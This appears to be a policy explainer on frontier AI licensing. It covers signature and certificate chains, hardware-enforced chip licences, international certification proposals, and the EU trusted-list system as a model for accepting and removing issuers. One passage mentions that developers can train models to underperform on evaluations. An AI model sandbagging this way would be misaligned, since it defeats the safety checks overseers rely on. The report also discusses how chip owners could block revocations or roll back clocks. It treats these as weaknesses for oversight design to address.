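# Deciding which authorities may issue frontier AI licences, and removing those that break the rules

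## How can a genuine AI licence be illegitimate?

A frontier AI licence is an official permission to train or deploy an AI model above a set level of computing power or capability. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. As of December 2026, no internationally recognised licence of this kind exists. If states created one, a laboratory would get its licence from its own country's regulator. Companies and governments elsewhere would need a way to decide which regulators' licences to accept, and a way to stop accepting licences from a regulator that broke the rules.

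The issuer is the body that grants and signs licences, usually a national regulator. A relying party is whoever must decide whether to accept a licence, such as a cloud provider, a chip maker or another state. Relying parties will rarely be able to inspect the laboratory themselves, so they will have to judge the licence from a signed document. Most of the difficulty arises because a signature proves little.

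### What a licence would permit, and who would check it

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the making of a frontier model into three stages that governments could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also combine these into a single licence, or require one only at deployment and attach conditions about how the model had been trained. Smith thought it a mistake to regulate deployment alone, since a rival state could steal a dangerous model from a poorly secured data centre before anyone had deployed it.

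Whatever the form, he wanted regulators to grant licences only after verified safety evaluations. These test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it will help a user build a biological weapon.

The simplest check would happen at a cloud provider, whose staff or software would examine the customer's licence before starting a large training run. A more ambitious idea is to build the check into the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. Such a device could block the chip from joining a very large training run without an unexpired licence, which an authority would grant once the developer had passed an audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar design, in which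 the chip slows down or stops if the regulator does not renew its authorisation. Cloud companies already use chips that can prove what software they are running, but according to the 2026 paper, there is still a substantial (though narrowing) gap between this commercial technology and anything that could withstand a state with physical access to the hardware.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

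A digital licence would depend on public-key cryptography. The regulator's computer generates a linked pair of numbers. The regulator keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot work out the private key in any useful time.

To sign a licence, the regulator first runs the text through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a document of any length into a number of limited size, called a hash. Changing one digit in the licence gives an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash. The regulator then combines the hash with its private key to produce the digital signature, which accompanies the licence.

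RSA, a common signature scheme, can be illustrated with very small numbers. The regulator picks two primes, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, together with a second number, 3. Its private key is 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. The regulator can find this key because it knows the primes. If the licence's hash is 4, the regulator raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 22 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A cloud provider checks the signature by raising 16 to the power of 3 and dividing by 22. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash the provider has computed from the licence text. If the laboratory had edited the licence to allow a bigger training run, the text would have given a different hash, perhaps 9, and the check would have failed. Real RSA keys typically replace 22 with a number of more than 600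 digits, and a forger would have to find its prime factors.

All of this proves that the signer held a particular private key, but not whose key it was. To establish that, the cloud provider needs a certificate, a signed document stating that a given public key belongs to a given body, for certain purposes and between certain dates. Somebody had to sign the certificate too, so the provider also needs that signer's public key and perhaps a further certificate for it, which creates a chain of certificates. The root key is the signing key at the top of the chain, from which all other trust in the system derives. No higher certificate supports it, and relying parties accept it because somebody chose to install its public half in their software or hardware.

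Web browsers already work this way. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, and the browser maker decides in advance which authorities its software trusts. A short chain could be enough for a licensing system, with the holder of the root key certifying each national regulator and the regulators signing licences. Software could check mathematically that a licence traces back to the root key, but people would still have to decide which root key to install and which regulators to certify.

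### Authentic, current and legitimate

A relying party needs to know whether a licence is authentic, current and legitimate. It is authentic if its signature comes from the issuer's key and nobody has altered the text. It is current if it has not expired and the issuer has not withdrawn it. It is legitimate if an authorised issuer granted it according to the agreed rules.

A licence can easily have some of these properties without the others. A one-year licence that a careful regulator granted two years ago is authentic and legitimate but no longer current. Someone who steals the regulator's private key can produce licences that are authentic and current but not legitimate. Something similar happened on the web in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, obtained fraudulent certificates for well-known websites.

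Software is good at checking that a licence is authentic, provided that it starts from the right root key. Checking that the licence is still in force is harder. Withdrawal does not change how a licence looks, so the relying party needs up-to-date information from the issuer. A chip in its owner's building may never get that information, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block any order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore preferred short-term licences that lapse unless the authority renews them, because blocking messages cannot keep such a licence valid.

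A licence is legitimate if its issuer was authorised and followed the rules. Software can check the authorisation in a certificate or a published list of accepted issuers, but it can't look up whether the issuer followed the rules, because that depends on what happened in an office and a laboratory before anyone signed the licence.

### A licence for a laboratory that skipped its evaluation

Suppose a group of states has agreed that no regulator may license a training run above a certain size until independent evaluators have tested the developer's previous model for dangerous capabilities. A laboratory in one of these states is in a hurry and skips the evaluation, but its regulator signs the licence anyway. The laboratory then takes the licence to a cloud provider in a second state, whose software checks it.

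1. The signature matches the text under the regulator's public key.
2. The regulator's certificate carries a good signature from the root key.
3. Today's date falls within the term of both the licence and the certificate.
4. Neither the licence nor the certificate appears among those withdrawn.
5. The name of the laboratory, the data centre and the size of the run all agree with the licence.

The software correctly reports that the licence is authentic and current and that its issuer is authorised. But the licence is illegitimate because the regulator signed it without having the required evaluation results, which the software doesn't check for.

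A cleverer program could not catch the fault from the same materials either. If the laboratory had done the evaluation and passed, the regulator would have signed the same text with the same key, and the cloud provider would have received the same file. A program that gets identical input in both cases must give the same answer, so checking the signature more carefully cannot distinguish the legitimate licence from the illegitimate one. Petrie and colleagues correctly observe that a licence is generally sufficient proof that somebody issued it, but it does not prove that anybody should have issued it.

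Even a genuine licence should not count if the evaluation behind it never took place. The cloud provider cannot carry out the inspection itself, so it accepts a regulator's signature instead, and that signature is useful only as evidence that the evaluation happened. If the provider goes ahead anyway, it trains a model about which nobody has the safety information that the rule was meant to secure.

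An obvious fix is to require more information in the licence file. A box marked "evaluation completed" adds little, because the regulator that issues the licence also ticks the box. A report signed by the evaluators is better. The software can reject a licence without one, so a regulator that wants to cheat needs an accomplice or a careless evaluator. But this still relies on the evaluators, who may have tested an older model or run only half the tests.

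Hardware might improve on this repair. Petrie and colleagues propose devices that could certify that a particular test had run on a particular model, without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. If anyone builds these devices, the regulator's word would no longer be the only evidence that a test took place. The quality of the test would still be in doubt, because a developer can train a model to underperform on evaluations, and Petrie and colleagues call defending against this a very difficult open problem. Disputes about legitimacy will also often be less clear-cut than a skipped test. One regulator may accept an evaluation that another considers too weak, and the agreed rules may not settle which of them is right.

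People have to discover a bad licence through an audit, a leak or an accident, and then somebody has to act on it. Usually the issuer withdraws the licence, which works if it made a mistake or lost control of its key. This fails when the regulator knowingly broke the rule, because the regulator is also the party with the power to withdraw the licence. Other states and companies can then remove the regulator, which means they stop accepting some or all of its signatures. In doing so, they may also reject licences that it properly granted to other laboratories.

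### Where licensing stands in December 2026

Proposals to license frontier AI date back to at least January 2024, when Smith discussed a framework from two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The idea reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* that it was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, opened the meeting. In his address, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was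 safe to train and safe to deploy. Bengio did not say who should issue the licences, or whether one country would have to honour another's.

Two days earlier, a group of leaders had published a more cautious joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also says UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The text does not mention licences, and nothing in it would let the institution grant or refuse permission to train a model.

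Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The text at launch has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. She may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined, since the call stayed open for endorsement.

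Which countries did not sign matters more than how many did. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed by 22 September. The United States objected to more than this text. In his speech to the General Assembly the same day, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). China, by contrast, called for shared global governance at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In Norway, whose prime minister was one of the call's two initiators, Professor Morten Goodwin told the broadcaster NRK that the call had no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. That is a fair description of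 the text, since it binds nobody.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a later document, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's text lists nine states and nine companies as signatories on 9 November, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China and India are again missing. The declaration comes closer to addressing whose approval counts, though it creates no licence either. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. It does not define a competent authority or set out a procedure for cases where one state doubts another's.

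## Who would issue frontier AI licences?

The Paris Declaration does not specify which national authorities count as competent. Most of the detailed proposals for AI licensing would have a national regulator issue licences, but they differ on who should supervise that regulator. Others would give the decision to a single international body, or to an organisation that the AI industry funds and a government oversees.

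### National regulators on their own

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has one of the simplest plans. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators that grant three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and it would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

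The compute licence would cover many operators. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need just over three years at full speed (10^8 seconds) to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it could hardly train a frontier model by itself. But a developer could split a large training run between several small centres, and a regulator that licensed only the biggest centres might miss the run.

The regulator ControlAI proposes could take away licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. The plan does not specify whether one country's regulator would have to honour another's licence, so the operator of a Japanese data centre would not know whether to accept a British one. It also does not specify what other countries could do about a regulator that was too lenient.

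### An international body that certifies regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm, or to a licensed firm for an unlicensed project.

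The IAIO would develop minimum standards with the regulators, then check whether each country has written them into its statutes and can enforce them reliably. Trager and colleagues compare this to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which assesses both a country's laws and the results its system achieves.

The enforcement test matters for cases like the laboratory that skipped its evaluation, because the law in that country may have been good. But a country would not obviously fail the test over one bad licence. The IAIO would be judging the whole regulatory system, and a competent regulator can make a mistake or give in to pressure once. To act on a single licence, the IAIO would need a rule setting how much improper licensing is enough for a country to fail.

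A certificate would have force because other countries would write it into their trade laws. Participating states would refuse AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked certification. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Countries that wanted to sell AI abroad would then have a commercial reason to regulate it properly. Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but states may also be more willing to accept such provisions where they already agree on the goal, which may partly explain the finding.

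Trager and colleagues add an optional rule that would make the system much stricter by certifying only countries that enforce the trade restrictions themselves. Sanctions usually suffer from free riding, since each government would rather leave the punishment to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate. Punishment would become the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change to the rules.

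Enforcement is hard when the offender is a large country. Suppose five countries share the AI market, and each one's share represents what the others gain by trading with it. Country A has 40 per cent, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each. If the IAIO withdraws A's certificate, the others must cut off A or lose their own certificates. B can comply and keep its trade with C, D and E, worth 35, or refuse and keep its trade with A, worth 40. On commercial grounds, B should leave the agreement with A. C must then choose between trade with D and E, worth 20, and trade with A and B, worth 65, so it leaves too and the agreement collapses.

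The agreement would survive if A instead had 30 per cent, B and C 25 each, and D and E 10 each. B would then be comparing the 45 per cent held by C, D and E with A's 30, and would stay. B complies as long as A's market is smaller than the combined markets of the other remaining members. This leaves out safety, alliances and reputation, which might make members more or less likely to stay. But it suggests that the rule would work best against countries that matter least to the AI trade.

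Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduced the strict agreement to a looser one, "if it survived at all". They respond that similar rules have worked in parts of maritime regulation, and that a small core group could start the scheme and expand it later. The maritime comparison is only partly reassuring, because so few countries host frontier AI laboratories.

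Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the IAIO would be hard to govern. The great powers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe aviation, but their interests in AI diverge more. One remedy would be to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would also put them on the board that supervised their own certification. Trager and colleagues describe how a country would earn its certificate in much more detail than how it would lose it.

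They claim that all states would benefit from the scheme. Countries with leading laboratories could keep technical secrets at home, because their own regulators would inspect the laboratories. A country that could not afford a specialist regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms and would keep only the power to punish them.

### Certification backed by control of chips

Import bans are hard to apply to software, which crosses borders without passing through a port, but chips are easier to stop. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment, which outsiders can detect and suppliers can withhold. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy than that equipment.

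Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, based a certification scheme on this fact. National regulators would again issue the licences. At first they would only be notified of large training runs, but over time they would come to approve them in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

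Belfield argued that chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He would start with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique identity, then add records of each change of ownership, random audits and security features on the chips. The agreement would back up the agency's safeguards only in the last of his four phases, so the chip controls would exist for some time without their main use in licensing. He expected that building the institutions could take years or decades.

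An international agency would have widely different compute thresholds to harmonise. Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, ControlAI chose 10^25 for its training licence, and Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 as an example. By Belfield's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 would have needed a licence under the two lower thresholds but not the highest, so two honest regulators could disagree about whether a laboratory needed one.

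A country removed under this scheme would stop receiving new chips but could go on using those it had, unless they contained the kind of expiring authorisation that Petrie and colleagues proposed. The effect would depend on how fast the frontier was moving. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. At anything like that pace, a country with a fixed stock of chips would soon fall behind. If better algorithms drove progress instead, the threat of removal would be weaker, and Belfield acknowledged that his proposals depend on computing power remaining central.

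A more serious objection is that a few governments, not the certifier, would control the chip supply. They might keep supplying an ally that had lost its certificate or refuse to supply a rival that had earned one. The United Nations paper notes that this use of computing hardware is contested because some countries already impose export controls. China would have particular reason to object. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade in order to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

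Belfield's scheme addresses this by tying chip supply to a published test, so a country that lost access could regain it by fixing its regulator. But this would work only if certified countries had some assurance that they could buy the chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for such exports, so the exporting government could still refuse for other reasons. A certificate on those terms would be worth much less to China than to a close American ally.

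Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. These arguments fit best with the certification schemes, which need rival states to want restraint and be able to check on each other. If they are right, an international certifier could check compliance, but it would still need both governments' consent, which looks unlikely at present. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

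### A single international licensor

A world licensing body would be simpler for relying parties, such as a cloud provider, which would need to trust only one issuer. It would also mean that no national government could license its own laboratory without proper scrutiny. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, argued for outside inspectors by comparing his agency to a company that checks lifts. He observed that people might find the notice in a lift less credible if it said the building's owner had done the inspection.

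Yet few of the well-known proposals go this far. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers an international organisation that would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Trager and colleagues cite this survey and a proposal by three leaders of OpenAI when they discuss an AI equivalent of the IAEA, an international agency that would inspect AI activities and refer violations to the UN Security Council. Such an agency could do this without having the power to issue licences.

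Recent treaty drafts also concentrate on tasks other than licensing. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests a political council, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) recommends a treaty under which states would pause AI development if AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. The institutes' decision would work more like a general stop order than a licence for a particular laboratory.

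The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI more capable than humans, has drafted a still more restrictive agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the signatories would monitor training above one threshold and prohibit it above a higher one. An advantage of banning the training of models above a certain size, rather than licensing it, is that nobody has to decide whose permission to accept.

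The main argument against an international licensor is that it could leak secrets. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, its inspectors might need to see how the laboratory built it, and they could take that knowledge to a rival state. Hackers could also steal it from the licensor's computers. Trager and colleagues think that international scrutiny of the most advanced firms would probably spread their technology, which is largely why they leave inspection to national regulators.

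After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services. To protect the sources, it limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. Trager and colleagues believe that similar precautions would help with AI, but they expect states with leading laboratories to withhold some information anyway. Devices that test a model without revealing it, like those Petrie and colleagues propose, would be a better solution if somebody could build them.

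There would also be no obvious way to remove a sole licensor that became careless or fell under one country's influence. Its member states could replace its leadership if they agreed to, and a dissatisfied state could refuse its licences. But that state would then have to set up another issuer, whereas under the certification model it would be rejecting only one regulator among many.

### An industry-run body under government supervision

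The American debate of 2026 began with direct government intervention and has since moved towards a private organisation. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration placed what amounted to limits on the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that President Trump also ordered a group led by the National Security Agency that month to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The government was already influencing which models could be released, without a licensing law.

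On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body funded by the American brokerage industry and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that month, describes how Hassabis's version would work. Companies would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

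At that point the body's approval would in effect be a deployment licence. It would not cover training, so someone could still steal a dangerous model before the company submitted it for release, which is the gap Smith identified. The government would presumably have to authorise the body and could withdraw that authorisation. This approach is attractive because much of the talent needed to test frontier models already works in the private sector.

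One worry is that companies would be paying their own examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. To limit this conflict, FINRA has more public governors than industry representatives on its board, but the article warns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to define "safe" and "tested", while letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

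This would help with the standards, but the body would still depend on the companies for information. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers file mandatory, confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated their own research. ARI is concerned that otherwise only the laboratories could tell whether the standards still matched what their models could do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Its recommendations, as summarised in Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, include accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" to oversee them.

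The White House has obtained a much looser arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement with AI companies announced on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House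 was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Because the agreement is a voluntary promise, it creates no licence that a foreign government could accept or reject.

Foreign governments might not accept an American industry body's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations article expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American organisation set international standards. They would have no vote on its board and no power to dismiss it, so their only remedy would be to ignore its decisions. Combining the designs is one way round this. Trager and colleagues would let each country choose its own regulatory mechanism as long as it met the common standards. The United States could use a body like FINRA, and an international certifier could test whether that body did its job. American companies would keep their preferred form of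 regulation, and other countries could rely on an outside judgement.

### Admission and removal compared

The table shows who would control the issuer under each design. The entries for an international licensor and those on removing an industry-run body are inferences.

| Design | Who signs the licence | Who admits the signer | Who can remove the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators alone (ControlAI) | National regulator | Its own government | Its own government; other states can only refuse its licences |
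| International certification (Trager and colleagues) | National regulator | Its own government, with the IAIO certifying the country | The IAIO, by withdrawing the certificate; participating states then restrict trade |
| Certification backed by chips (Belfield) | National regulator | Its own government, with the International AI Agency certifying the national system | The agency, by withdrawing certification; exporting states then stop chip supplies |
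| Single international licensor | International body | The states that create it | Those states acting together; one state can only leave or refuse its licences |
| Industry-run body (Hassabis's proposal) | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | The US government | The US government; other states can only refuse its approvals |

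## How does an official list of trusted issuers work?

If national regulators signed AI licences, cloud providers and chip makers would need a reliable list of the regulators to accept. The European Union already has lists of this kind for electronic signatures. A contract signed in Estonia must be valid in Spain, where nobody may have heard of the company that confirmed the signer's identity. Each country therefore publishes a signed list of the companies it has approved, and the European Commission publishes a signed list of those lists. The system has a clear procedure for removing a company but almost no means of removing a country, which is a serious gap for AI licences because the issuers would usually be state regulators.

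### How a company gets its status

The legal basis for the lists is the eIDAS Regulation, a 2014 EU law revised in 2024. It governs trust services, such as issuing the certificates that link a signature to a named person. Some of these services have "qualified" status, which gives them extra legal force. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and every member state must recognise it wherever in the EU its certificate was issued.

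A company that wants to offer a qualified service first needs a report from a conformity assessment body, which is an accredited auditor. The company sends the report to the supervisory body, the regulator that each state designates. The supervisory body makes its own checks, normally within three months, and grants qualified status if it is satisfied. A state can agree to use another state's supervisory body instead of setting up its own.

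The company must then pay for a new audit at least every two years and hand over the report within three working days. The supervisory body can also order an audit at any time. If it finds a fault, it tells the company to fix it, usually by a deadline. If the company doesn't, the supervisory body can withdraw the status of the whole company or only of the affected service, depending on how serious, lasting and harmful the failure is. Companies can also be fined, and the maximum fine must be at least €5 million or 1 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

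A trusted list depends heavily on the auditors. Delos noted in *Trusted Lists* (2019) that the EU had no common certification scheme and had as many schemes as accredited auditors. The revised regulation requires the Commission to set common standards for audits. An AI licensing system would face a harder version of this problem, because experts disagree much more about how to test a frontier model than about how to check a customer's identity.

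### Why the listing itself confers the status

After the supervisory body approves a company, the company must wait until the national list shows its new status before it starts offering the service. The European Commission's *EU Trusted Lists* says a company is qualified only if it appears on a list, and calls this a "constitutive effect". Earlier national lists were merely informative, according to slides from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

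With an informative list, a bank could find a company listed as approved and later learn that the regulator had withdrawn its approval the month before. A constitutive list avoids this because the file that software reads also settles the legal position. But clerical errors matter more, because a company that has passed every check still cannot offer the service if an official forgets to add it.

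If AI regulators got their authority to issue licences from being on the list, a cloud provider could check the list to know for certain whether an issuer was authorised, and nobody would have to read a foreign government's decisions.

### What an entry contains

ETSI, a European standards organisation, defines the format of the lists. Its 2015 standard requires each company's legal name, registration number and contact details, followed by the services it offers. For each service, the list gives the type, the public key used to check its signatures, the current status and the exact time that status began. The status of a qualified service is either "granted" or "withdrawn". If a company starts using a new key for a service, the service needs a new entry.

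*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) has since moved EU law to a newer version of the standard, to cover new kinds of service and to change how states sign their lists. The change took effect on 29 April 2026.

The choice of which key to list affects how precisely the supervisory body can act. A company may use one top key to certify several lower ones, each for a different group of customers. If the national list contains only the top key, the supervisory body must respond to a problem with one lower key by changing the status of everything beneath the top one. If each lower key had its own entry, it could withdraw one without affecting the others.

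States must never delete a withdrawn company or its history from the list. Suppose a tenant signs a twenty-year lease in 2024 and the company behind the signature loses its status in 2026. If the parties go to court in 2035, the judge needs to know whether the company was qualified when the tenant signed. If the state had deleted the entry in 2026, the company would appear never to have been approved.

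ETSI forbids states from backdating a change of status, because the list's history would be of little use if they could rewrite it. This protects people who have already checked a signature and acted on the result. But if a thief steals a company's key on 1 June and the supervisory body withdraws the company's status on 20 June, the list will always show the company as qualified for those nineteen days. The company can revoke the thief's certificates one by one, but each revocation takes effect only when the company publishes it.

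### Checking a signature against both levels

Suppose a Spanish bank receives a loan agreement that a customer has signed in Estonia. The bank's software carries out roughly these steps:

1. It downloads the Commission's List of Trusted Lists from an address printed in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
2. It checks the signature on this top list, starting from the certificates printed in the same notice, and makes sure the list has not expired.
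3. It finds the pointer to Estonia, which gives the address of the Estonian list and the certificates that Estonia uses to sign it.
4. It downloads the Estonian list and checks its signature and expiry date.
5. It looks up the company that certified the customer and finds the status of its service at the time of signing.
6. It uses the company's public key to check the customer's certificate, and that certificate to check the agreement. It also checks that the company had not revoked the certificate before the customer signed.

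The full legal test has a few more conditions, for instance that the customer used an approved device to make the signature.

In steps 2 and 4, the software trusts only the exact certificates that the state has notified and the Commission has published, regardless of who issued them. This differs from the chain of certificates that a web browser follows, because no higher authority has to vouch for the key that signs a national list. *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*, a status page on a Portuguese government website, shows that in September 2026 the lists of Germany and Iceland both passed the check, although Germany was signing with a certificate it had issued to itself and Iceland with one from an issuer with "test" in its name.

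DigitalSign, a Portuguese company, issued the Commission's own certificate. Its qualified status presumably depends on the Portuguese list, which software finds through the Commission's list, so it would be circular for the software to trust the certificate because DigitalSign issued it. ETSI's procedure avoids this by starting from the certificates in the Official Journal, which somebody has to enter when setting up the software.

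The Commission also needs a way to replace its signing keys without asking everyone to repeat that step. The European Commission's *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation* describes how it does this by publishing a special version of the top list, called a pivot, which contains the new set of certificates and carries a signature from the old set. Software that has only the old set can check the pivot, load the new set and repeat the process with each later pivot until it is up to date. Users have fifteen days to adjust, during which the Commission signs with neither the new certificates nor the ones it is retiring.

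Pivots suit planned changes. They would be much less useful after a theft, because a thief with a current signing key could also forge a pivot. In an emergency, the Commission can publish a completely new set of certificates in the Official Journal, but the people who run the software then have to install it.

Even a planned update of this kind can cause trouble. In April 2026 the Commission scheduled a new notice with new certificates. Open-EID's *LOTL update April 2026*, a guide for users of Estonia's signature-checking software, warned that unless operators made the change before 29 April, many installations would stop working because they could not load the top list or any national list. AI chips in sealed enclosures would be much harder to update than a bank's server, so their designers would have to plan for a change of root key before selling the chips. The designers would also have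 to decide who could authorise the change, perhaps by sharing control of the key among several holders.

### What the sequence numbers and dates protect against

A valid signature shows that a list is genuine but not that it is the latest one. Suppose a company's key is stolen and Estonia withdraws the company's status on Monday. The thief has also broken into a bank's network and feeds the bank's software a copy of the previous Friday's list. The signature on that copy is valid, and the copy still gives the company's status as "granted".

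Sequence numbers help against this trick. Each new version of a list has a higher number than the last, so if the bank's software has already received version 74, it can reject version 73. But a newly installed program has no earlier version to compare, and a program that the thief has cut off from updates since Friday has not received any version issued after that.

The next-update date limits the damage in those cases. Every list gives a date, at most six months after issue, by which the publisher will replace it, and software should discard the list after that date. The thief's copy then stops working even if no warning gets through. For the same reason, Petrie and colleagues prefer AI licences that lapse unless an authority renews them. Both methods need a trustworthy clock, because an owner who can turn back a chip's clock can keep using an old list.

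According to the Portuguese status page, the current top list on 21 September 2026 was number 394. The Commission had issued it on 10 September, and the next update was due by 10 March 2027. The list pointed to 31 national lists: those of the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and a closed British one. Italy was on version 223 of its list, and Ireland and Iceland were both on version 41. Most countries allowed themselves the full six months between updates, but Poland allowed only three.

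Six months would be a long time for a list of AI licence issuers to remain valid. If the list's managers removed a regulator the day after publishing a version valid for six months, a chip whose owner had blocked updates could keep accepting that regulator's licences for about 180 days, which could be long enough to finish a large training run. A list that expired every week would reduce the delay to a few days.

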